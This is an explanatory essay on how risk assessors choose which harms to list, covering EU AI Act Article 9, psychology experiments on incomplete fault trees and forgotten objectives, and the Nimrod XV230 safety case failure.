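# Selective risk enumeration: how assessors choose which harms to count

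## How a harm gets onto a risk list, or stays off it

Selective risk enumeration is the practice of putting some harms on the list that a risk assessment will examine and leaving others off. All assessors do it to some degree, since nobody can study everything that might go wrong with an aircraft, a chemical or an AI system. It matters because enumeration comes first in the process. Industries use different terms, but in most risk assessments the assessor identifies the harms that could occur (risk enumeration), estimates how likely and how severe each one is, judges whether that level of risk is acceptable, and reduces it where it is not.

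The later steps of a risk assessment cover only the harms listed at the start. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The assessor lists wrong rankings and system outages, but not the gradual loss of the nurses' own skill at ranking. Nobody then estimates how fast the skill fades, sets a level at which the hospital should step in, or schedules shifts without the software. The finished assessment may still be careful and correct about everything in it. An outsider who could dispute a bad estimate will notice a missing harm only if they already have it in mind.

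### The documents and the lists in them

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company or public body that runs the system usually writes it, often with consultants, and a regulator or internal safety authority reads it before letting the system operate. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them too. The argument commonly starts with the claim that the installation is acceptably safe, supports it by claiming that the operator has controlled each hazard, and supports those claims with tests and calculations. It therefore depends on the list including every hazard that matters, and testing the listed hazards cannot show that it does.

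An impact assessment is a study, made before a decision, of the effects a project, product or service may have. The practice spread from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The agency or the project's developer writes the study. Practitioners use the term "scoping" for the step of listing which effects to study. Officials use the study to decide, residents and campaigners use it to object, and judges read it if somebody sues. Later laws extended the model to data protection and, in the EU, to the largest social media platforms.

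Frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish for managing the most severe risks of their most capable models, are much younger. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in 2023. A company's staff write its framework and are its main users, because it sets out when they must test a model and which safeguards they must add before release. Researchers, journalists and investors also read it, as do public authorities now that the EU and California regulate the largest developers. A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability level for each that triggers stronger safeguards. Dangers outside those areas have no such level, so no test result can trigger stronger safeguards against them.

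The rule behind a risk list determines what the assessor must put on it. Under a closed list, the assessor has to examine only a fixed set of named hazards. Under an open list, no hazards are named in advance, and the assessor must identify all risks that meet a general test. Under a mixed list, the assessor must examine named hazards and also search for others, as in the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

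An inspector can check a closed list quickly, because an entry is either there or missing, but the list becomes outdated as circumstances change. Early EU chemicals laws dealt with specific substances and isolated hazards. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes how that approach failed to address repeated exposure to many chemicals at once. Lawmakers then moved to a broader system. An open list can cover a hazard that no legislator thought of, but the assessor decides what passes the test, so an inspector who disagrees has to dispute the assessor's judgment.

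### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

The most common test for an open list is whether a risk is reasonably foreseeable, meaning roughly that a sensible assessor should have expected it. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets this test for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

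The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate the risks that may emerge from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others that monitoring reveals after sale. Finally, they must adopt measures to address the risks identified in the first step, so as worded, the duty to act on a risk arises only after the provider has identified it. The Act describes the process as continuous and iterative, so a later round can add a risk that an earlier one missed.

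The Act does not define when a risk is reasonably foreseeable. Its closest guidance is on misuse, where an explanatory passage, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 65* page, refers to uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Legal scholars have proposed two readings of how hard a provider must look for risks. Under the first, the effort should grow with the size of the potential harm, so a provider could almost never justify missing a catastrophe. The second, drawn from the economics of accident law, lets the provider stop once further searching would cost more than it can be expected to yield. Both readings require some idea of how large an undiscovered harm might be, which is difficult to judge when nobody has looked for it.

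The Commission's 2021 proposal covered known and foreseeable risks, without the word "reasonably". During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", while the European Parliament wanted to cover "reasonably foreseeable" ones. A mass-casualty failure with a remote chance of happening is foreseeable, but it will never be among the most likely failures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), who compared the versions in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* while the text was still under negotiation, thought the Council's limit perhaps too narrow and preferred the Parliament's.

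The final text includes both the Parliament's phrase and a second, under-discussed limit from the Council's draft. Paragraph 3 confines the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. A provider may therefore have no duty to list a risk it foresees.

The case for adding "reasonably" is that an assessor with enough time and imagination can always foresee one more risk, so a provider under the 2021 wording could never know that it had finished. Fraser and Bello y Villarino made a parallel argument about another absolute duty in the proposal, to reduce risks "as far as possible". They drew on medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to cost. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop,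 and some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. If that advice was typical, manufacturers still weighed costs under the strict rule, but out of inspectors' sight. The evidence is an industry group's paper and some published advice, not a survey of what manufacturers did, so it makes this outcome plausible without establishing how often it happened.

The drawback of the change is that whoever makes the judgment also has to pay for what it requires. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that commercial providers have an interest in settling doubts in whichever way is cheaper, and they call this a strong objection. They think lawmakers can meet it by requiring providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution and by giving regulators and affected people a say. Article 9 as enacted does not require providers to consult anyone outside the company.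 Under Recital 65, providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but only in choosing safeguards, after the risks have already been listed.

The same article explains that reasonableness in common-law negligence depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. Some jurisdictions require no precautions against insignificant risks. An assessor who applies those factors to one affected person at a time will find many small harms insignificant, no matter how many people they affect.

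These requirements do not bind providers yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 9. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the requested standards, on quality management. The rest were unfinished, so providers still lack an agreed technical description of a sufficient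 search for risks.

### Diffuse harm and slow harm

A diffuse harm is spread over many people or causes, so that each instance is small or hard to trace. Exhaust fumes shorten lives across a city, but no doctor can tie one patient's illness to one car. A slow harm builds up over months or years with no single event that marks it, as when a worker goes partly deaf after standing beside a loud press for twenty years. Many harms are both diffuse and slow.

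Kommerskollegium argues that much of the harm AI does to society is of this kind, and that EU law is poorly suited to deal with it. Heidi Lund, the trade policy adviser who wrote the analysis, distinguishes effects on the information people receive, on how they interpret it, and on what they choose to do. In one example, a user pauses on a weight-loss video. The recommender system treats the pause as a sign of interest and shows more and increasingly extreme videos of the same kind, while medical advice and recovery stories appear less often. Any damage comes from the sequence, and from the same sequence reaching a very large number of people, so no single video need be unlawful or even harmful.

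Such damage is hard to trace to one actor because it results from the combined effects of many design decisions, each of them lawful. Kommerskollegium adds that behavioural and cognitive harm is difficult to define and prove, and that regulating it raises concerns about free expression. Responsibility is also split between market surveillance authorities, which deal with products, and platform regulators, which deal with services, while no single regulator is responsible for risks to society at large. EU product safety law can in principle cover psychological harm, but on Lund's account it does so in practice only when the harm is concrete, immediate and attributable.

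It is less clear how much harm goes uncounted for these reasons. The analysis describes its evidence as stronger than people often acknowledge, and cites large field experiments, including one on 61 million people that tested whether social messages on Facebook affected voting. Such experiments show that a platform can shift behaviour, but not that ordinary ranking leaves people worse off over years, and a footnote in the analysis notes that researchers still dispute the size and effects of filter bubbles. The legal argument holds despite this doubt, because a duty to identify risks should apply before anyone has proved the harm. The law can also address diffuse harms in principle. Kommerskollegium itself points out that competition and environmental law already take account of scale and repetition.

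### Six ways a harm drops out

Assessors seldom have to remove a harm from a risk list, because the criteria for inclusion usually keep it from being listed in the first place. Six criteria recur, and each has a legitimate use.

Whether a harm gets onto the list depends first on how harm is defined. Article 9 covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so a weakened market or a public that no longer agrees on which sources are reliable counts only if the assessor can restate it as an injury to one of those. In the hospital, if harm means injury to patients, the nurses' declining skill doesn't count until a patient is injured because of it. Any definition needs some limit, because a duty to prevent everything bad would give an assessor no guidance.

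Next, the assessor draws a boundary around the system. The software's developer may examine the ranking program and leave out the crowded ward where tired staff follow its output without checking. Engineers have a fair reason for this, since they know their own product best. But whoever draws the boundary can also make it narrow. Under Article 9, much depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. Under the 2026 amendments, whether something is a "safety component" likewise depends on whether its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate danger, and this category helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk.

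A severity threshold keeps attention on the worst outcomes, which is sensible when time and money are short. But when assessors apply it per person or per incident, it tends to exclude harm that is spread widely. A threshold of €1,000 per person would exclude a loss of €5 to each of 20 million people, a total of €100 million.

Some assessors include only harms they can measure. This guards against speculation and makes later testing possible, since Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics defined in advance. It also favours harms that somebody has already studied. Errors in patient ranking are easy to count, but a loss of clinical judgment may have no accepted measure, and nobody will develop one while assessors leave that harm out.

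A short time horizon can also keep slow harms off the list. A three-month hospital trial cannot detect a decline that takes five years, and a five-year forecast may be little better than a guess. Monitoring after release, which Article 9 requires, is the obvious remedy, but it works only if someone has chosen to monitor the right thing.

Finally, an assessor may accept that a harm is real but assign it to someone else. Article 9(3) does this by law for risks that providers cannot reasonably address. This makes sense when another party is better able to act, as a hospital is with staff training. But if nobody checks that the other party has accepted the task, the harm can end up on neither party's list. For example, the developer may leave training to the hospital while the hospital assumes that the developer has assessed the product.

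### Four grades of evidence about an omission

Both honest and dishonest assessors can use any of these criteria, and readers can rarely tell from the list alone which kind of assessor wrote it. Claims about an omission therefore need to be graded by how strong the evidence in the record is about the assessor's conduct, not by how bad the harm was.

1. *Unexplained.* The harm is missing and the assessor has given no reason. Oversight, a private judgment that the harm was trivial, and deliberate suppression would all look the same from outside.
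2. *Explained by a stated criterion.* The assessor has published a rule, such as a severity threshold, and the harm fails it. Critics can attack the rule or the way the assessor applied it, but the decision is in the open.
3. *Found deficient.* A court, regulator or official inquiry has examined the assessment and concluded that the harm belonged in it, or that the search was inadequate. Carelessness or a misreading of the law is enough for such a finding, so it does not by itself establish a motive.
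4. *Knowing and self-serving.* Internal documents, testimony or formal findings show that the assessor knew of the harm and that leaving it out served the assessor's interest. Only this grade justifies the term strategic omission. An interest in a short list is not sufficient evidence, because almost every commercial assessor has one, including those who list their risks in good faith.

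## Experiments on what people miss when a list is incomplete

An unexplained gap in a risk list may mean only that the assessor never thought of the harm. Psychologists have measured this and found that it happens very often to people who gain nothing from a short list. They have also found that people who read an incomplete list give too little weight to what it omits, even when told that something is probably missing.

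### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks in systems with little accident history, such as nuclear reactors and radioactive waste stores. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein chose a more familiar failure, a car that will not start. Their tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. The branches listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh category covered "all other problems", and the instructions said that the named categories probably did not include every possibility.

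The researchers asked college students to divide 100 delayed trips among the tree's branches, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages. The 93 students who saw the full tree assigned 8 delays to "all other problems" and a total of 39 to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another 29 students saw a tree without those three branches. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned 47 delays to "all other problems", but they assigned 14. They gave most of the missing delays to the remaining branches, and assigned 43 to the battery, compared with 26 in the first group.

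The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other problems", if readers had allowed for the gap | What readers gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
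| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. On average, though, the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They gave "all other problems" about half of what it should have had, while the students who saw the same pruned tree gave it less than a third. With so few mechanics, the difference may be due to chance.

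The figures in the third column come from other people's guesses, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that judgments depend on how the tree was drawn, but it can't show which drawing leads to better estimates.

A second study produced the same result and also asked how likely a car is to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree gave a lower probability than people who saw the full one. The first study could not have shown this drop because its answers had to add up to 100, so any probability not given to the missing causes went to the remaining categories. The drop is the more worrying finding for risk assessment, since an assessor who works from a short list of causes may report a lower total risk without anyone having argued that any particular cause is unlikely.

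### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however one describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the formula:

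P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B, given that exactly one of them is true. The term s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the person's evidence for that description. Support may come from hard data, or only from how easily examples come to mind.

The theory's other assumption concerns what happens when someone names the parts of a description. If A₁ and A₂ are the two parts of A, then:

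s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the parts can therefore add support but not reduce it. Koehler and colleagues suggest that naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those they already had in mind more prominent. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause. Other people judged cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%, although the three categories together make up all natural causes.

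Suppose a hospital manager has to judge whether the next serious incident with the patient-ranking software will come from a wrong ranking or from something else. The manager gives a wrong ranking a support of 6. If the form lists outages, typing errors and nurses' fading skill as the alternatives, and each has a support of 2, the alternatives total 6 and the probability of a wrong ranking is judged to be 6/12, or 50%. If the form lists only "something else", the manager may think of little besides outages, and the alternatives' support might fall to 3. The judged probability of a wrong ranking then rises to 6/9, or 67%, and that of the alternatives falls from 50% to 33%, although the manager has learned nothing new about the software.

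The same arithmetic works on the fault-tree averages if the branches left on the tree kept the support they had before. Under that assumption, "all other problems" had about 19% of the support for the students that its contents had when the full tree listed them. The figure was the same for both pruned trees, although they lacked different branches. For the mechanics, it was about 35%.

Koehler and colleagues also found that this discount grows when the evidence for the named possibility is strong. They asked 115 students and staff at Stanford University to judge, from one course a person had taken, how likely that person was to be studying each of four social sciences. Participants were told that everyone described was studying one of the four, so their answers for each person should have totalled 100%. The totals were higher than that for all but seven participants, and the excess was larger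 for courses that fitted social science well, such as statistics, than for courses that did not, such as physics. The researchers suggest that people with good evidence for one answer don't bother to think through the others. None of these experiments tested whether this also happens in risk assessment. If it does, thorough work on the named hazards would make assessors less curious about the rest.

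### Rival explanations and replications

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested whether people give a low figure to "all other problems" because they sensibly assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. The study varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree contains, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimate to them. They did find support for availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when examples come easily to mind. They also found that ambiguous categories add to the underestimate. A driver who thinks of a bad ignition switch but sees no ignition branch might count it under the battery, which lowers the figure for "all other problems" even though the driver forgot nothing.

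Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer an explanation that does not involve forgetting. They found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for the categories a question lists, and they suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. Each category would start at 14% on a full tree of seven categories and at 25% on a pruned tree of four. The three missing branches and "all other problems" would therefore start at a combined 57% on the full tree, while "all other problems" alone would start at 25% on the pruned one.

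The fault-tree results also fit this account. But if people lean towards equal shares, the full tree distorts their judgment too, and 47% was not the right answer. An assessor could also change the result just by choosing the categories. Splitting accidents into five entries and putting all slow harms into one would favour accidents before anyone gathered evidence.

Later tests have mostly supported these effects. *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) gave participants descriptions of patients, with either a short or a longer list of possible diagnoses. The probabilities they assigned totalled more than 100% in all three cases, and the excess was greater with the longer list. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which the wording of a question prompted people to think of either two possible outcomes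 or several. The wording changed the answers to a question about the weather, had a less certain effect on one about a sports competition, and had no effect on one about business.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) proposes that people judge probability by drawing a few examples from memory or imagination, so anything that makes examples easier to produce raises the estimate. But Leblanc (1996), in a master's thesis at McMaster University, found that naming alternatives weakens belief in the main hypothesis only if the alternatives are plausible, and that the effect reverses when the main hypothesis is far stronger than the rest. An assessor who adds far-fetched entries to a risk list may therefore make the leading hazard seem even more likely.

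These accounts differ more on the cause than on the result. None offers a reason to expect that people will weigh a catch-all category as heavily as they would its contents listed by name.

### Goals that people forgot to list

The students in the fault-tree experiments read a list someone else had written, but risk assessors usually have to write their own. The closest test of that task concerns goals rather than hazards. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The participants then saw a master list of possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down.

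In the first study, 62 business students gave their objectives for choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives on the master list but had thought of only 6.0 of them on their own. They had missed an average of four of the ten objectives they ranked as most important, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five.

Bond and colleagues suspected that students might overrate the objectives they had thought of themselves. In a second study, 70 executive students therefore chose their top ten objectives straight away, and 63 of them ranked the ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones were their own. On average, the students had missed 3.8 of their ten, and 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first.

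People missed many of their objectives even when they had more time to think. In the third study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to consider what they wanted. The researchers told them to return to the question repeatedly, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder. The students still missed 53% of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives at 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ones they had produced at 7.4.

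Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that the master list suggested objectives to participants or that they ticked items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and the missed objectives got high ratings. In the third study, they also asked participants to rate an objective that nobody had mentioned or ticked. It scored only 2.9, so participants did not value every objective they were shown. Laziness is also a weak explanation for the missed objectives. If it were the cause, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have discovered the most on the master list, and they did not. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the studies do not show that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

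They also describe how Keeney began helping Seagate, a maker of disc drives, to work out the objectives of its new software company in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and others, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 36% of them.

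The 39 objectives fell into eight categories. All 12 executives named at least one objective for building a good software organisation, and at least half named one in every other category except society. Only one executive named an objective for society, although the interviews had covered the subject. The researchers do not discuss this result, but it is directly relevant to diffuse harm, because it is what one would expect if people find it easier to think of those they deal with every day than of the public at large. However, the study covered only one company, and Keeney was asking about goals rather than dangers.

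Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, compared several ways of getting people to produce more objectives. Two prompts raised the number without lowering the quality. One gave people the names of categories to think about, and the other warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better.

The fault-tree instructions also contained a warning, but it helped little. However, the 2010 participants had to come up with the missing items, while the fault-tree participants only had to put a number on a category called "all other problems", which they could do without thinking of any specific problems. A mixed list can involve either task. The duty to look for further risks may work much as the challenge did if assessors have to write some down, but if they can meet it by declaring the remaining risk to be small, the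 fault-tree results suggest that the declaration is unreliable.

### Which harms come to mind

Forgetting matters more because some harms come to mind much more easily than others. In another set of experiments, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. Slovic and colleagues report that participants overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated unspectacular ones, which kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. Participants estimated nearly four times as many deaths from homicide as from diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many Americans.

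Newspaper coverage may partly explain the participants' errors. Over a year, two American papers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The coverage and the errors followed much the same pattern, though Slovic and colleagues caution that public opinion may also shape coverage.

These participants judged causes that the researchers had already listed, so the results are only indirect evidence about which causes they would have listed on their own. But if people underestimate a cause because few examples come to mind, they are also likely to forget to list it. This is typically true of diffuse and slow harms. Slovic and colleagues describe slowness in detecting chronic, cumulative effects as a common failing of expert assessments. Their example is coal power, where people had long counted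 accidents to miners among the harms but were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems.

### From students and mechanics to professional assessors

None of the experiments described here involved professional safety assessors drawing up a real risk list, and none concerned AI risks. The nearest evidence comes from experts in other fields. Besides the mechanics and the Seagate executives, Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which physicians and options traders gave probabilities that totaled more than 100%. Expertise evidently does not remove the effect, but the mechanics' results leave open whether expertise reduces it.

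Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study that provides some evidence of overconfidence among engineers, though not of forgotten hazards. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained the actual height.

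Engineers also overlook entire ways a system can fail. Several early flights of the DC-10 airliner failed because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Slovic and colleagues chose such cases because they went wrong, so the cases show that experts can miss a serious hazard, but not how often they do.

Unlike the students, professional assessors also have months rather than minutes, checklists from earlier projects, colleagues, and often an outside reviewer. The internship study suggests that more time alone helps little. Pooling people's lists is more promising, since the 12 Seagate executives together produced a far better list than any one of them. But pooling works only to the extent that people forget different things, and engineers with the same training may well overlook the same hazards. Assessors can also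 use formal methods to estimate how many hazards a search has missed.

These findings make innocent omission a plausible explanation for a gap in a risk list, and they weaken any argument that someone acted in bad faith because the harm they left out was important. The business students missed objectives that they later ranked first, even though they had every reason to want those on the list. Hindsight makes such gaps hard to forgive. *The Inconvenient Public*, an essay on product liability, describes producers who would never have imagined the use that led to an accident. Under the AI Act, a provider's honest failure to imagine a misuse would not settle whether it was reasonably foreseeable, because the test is what a sensible assessor should have expected.

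The same essay points out that producers also have a motive for blaming the user, since nobody wants to be responsible for another person's misfortune. Poor imagination and self-interest often lead to the same short list, and an experiment on students cannot show which of them shaped a particular company's list. Earlier drafts, minutes and warnings from staff sometimes provide that evidence. If someone had named the harm before the assessor finished the list, forgetting does not fully explain the omission.

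## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and what it shows about AI safety cases

A harm can be on a risk list and still get no serious attention. This happened with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before, and it included a separate entry for the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, fuel close to a very hot duct.

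The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. In it, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case the best opportunity to find design flaws that had lain dormant for years, and concludes that careful work on it would have prevented the accident.

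### Fuel beside a hot duct

The duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to an account published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, it ran close to fuel pipes along the bottom of a bay by the No. 7 fuel tank. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, said the hot-air pipes were at 400 degrees. The crew could not get into the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

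The hazard grew in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack to the system about ten years later, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source. The MOD said in a statement carried by WiredGov (2007) that the fuel probably reached the hot metal through a gap between two types of insulation.

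Engineers call this a zonal hazard because it arises from systems that share one zone of the aircraft. One engineer checking only the fuel system and another checking only the ducts could both have done good work and missed it. AAPWG, an MOD working group on ageing aircraft, points out in a paper that many aircraft entered service before zonal analysis was an established technique, and that modifications may have invalidated any earlier analysis. The MOD therefore had good reason to want a fresh review of an old fleet.

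### What happened to hazard H73

A hazard log is the register that supports a safety case. Each entry describes a danger and its possible causes, records the controls on it, and rates the risk by likelihood and severity. An entry normally stays open until somebody has shown that the controls are adequate. The safety argument seldom repeats these details, and may simply claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the log. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, counts this among the classic traps, because the evidence in the log may be much weaker than the claim.

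BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case from 2001. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed the fleet, carried out the third phase, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. None of the operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part, and very few knew the safety case existed.

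When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for more work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both groups, so the company had identified the danger without properly assessing it.

The project team then had to settle the outstanding entries, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, team leader George Baber told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" in the hazard analysis, and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. "Improbable" describes only likelihood, but it makes an overall risk rating of "Tolerable" much easier to reach, because even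 a fire that would kill everyone on board can look tolerable if nobody expects it to happen.

Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". In the Review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he criticises managers for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. Whoever judged the fire improbable therefore lacked the two studies most relevant to the question. The fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to regard leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

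He also wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", which is only partly accurate as a description of the log, because H73 was listed but its assessment failed. But he believed competent assessors would also have identified the fire risk from the refuelling equipment, which he considered the most likely source of the fuel. An entry about a hot duct does not make assessors work through all the ways fuel might reach it. A broad entry may also get less weight than its contents would have received if listed separately, as in the fault-tree experiments.

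### Findings on competence and motive

Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Much of the Review's summary describes plain bad work. BAE Systems planned the job poorly and rushed it. The MOD team gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the reports.

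Haddon-Cave's most serious finding about motive was that, at the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the task and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. He thought this raised questions about the company's ethical culture.

That is evidence of knowing conduct, the highest of the grades set out earlier, but only of concealing how many entries were unfinished. Haddon-Cave did not find that anyone had recognised H73 as a deadly flaw and hidden it. He attributed the "Tolerable" rating to an MOD team that was "sloppy and complacent". The concealment still mattered, because a team that believed the work was finished had less reason to examine what remained closely.

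BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings, apologised unreservedly and said that it had already made improvements. At the start of its statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company described the failings as being "in our application of our internal processes and procedures". That wording fits rushed work and missing checks better than a deliberate failure to disclose.

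Haddon-Cave attributed the MOD team's conduct partly to the pressure it was under, though he did not excuse it. From 2000 the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demand for the Nimrod and delays to its replacement kept the old aircraft flying. Baber said he at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. The coroner accused the MOD of a "cavalier approach to safety", which Haddon-Cave called unjustified. He saw the main problems as structural, cultural and procedural.

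Warnings had also come from lower in the organisation. In 1998 a review team reported low manning, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. In the notes of a meeting that September, these concerns are dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Asking for evidence is reasonable, but when a maintenance workforce gradually erodes, people make many complaints before there is an accident to count.

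Behind all of this, Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but weaker than it seemed, because the refuelling equipment had been permanently fitted for only about half that time, the aircraft were older, and the RAF had begun to use them much more heavily in the late 1990s.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

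Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the format itself encourages this kind of complacency. Her best-known statement of the argument is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper that other researchers date to 2011 and a library record lists as Leveson (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among her criticisms and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. Someone whose task is to show that an aircraft is acceptably safe will look for successful tests and years of uneventful service, and can easily leave aside a history of small leaks because it does not help with that task.

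A post headed *NYTimes* on a safety engineers' mailing list, apparently by Leveson, argues that independent reviewers suffer from the same bias as the people who write the safety case. She also doubts that regulators can realistically have the expertise to judge every argument on its merits. She expects prescriptive rules based on past experience to work better.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research which found that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

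The disagreement is mostly about whether the alternatives are any better. In a reply on the same mailing list, headed *Fwd*, one engineer argues that all safety assurance needs strong review, and suggests that an explicit argument may help where the regulations leave room for choice. Another participant, in a message also headed *Fwd*, is willing to believe that safety cases lead to more false conclusions of safety in the American oil industry, but objects to calling the cause confirmation bias.

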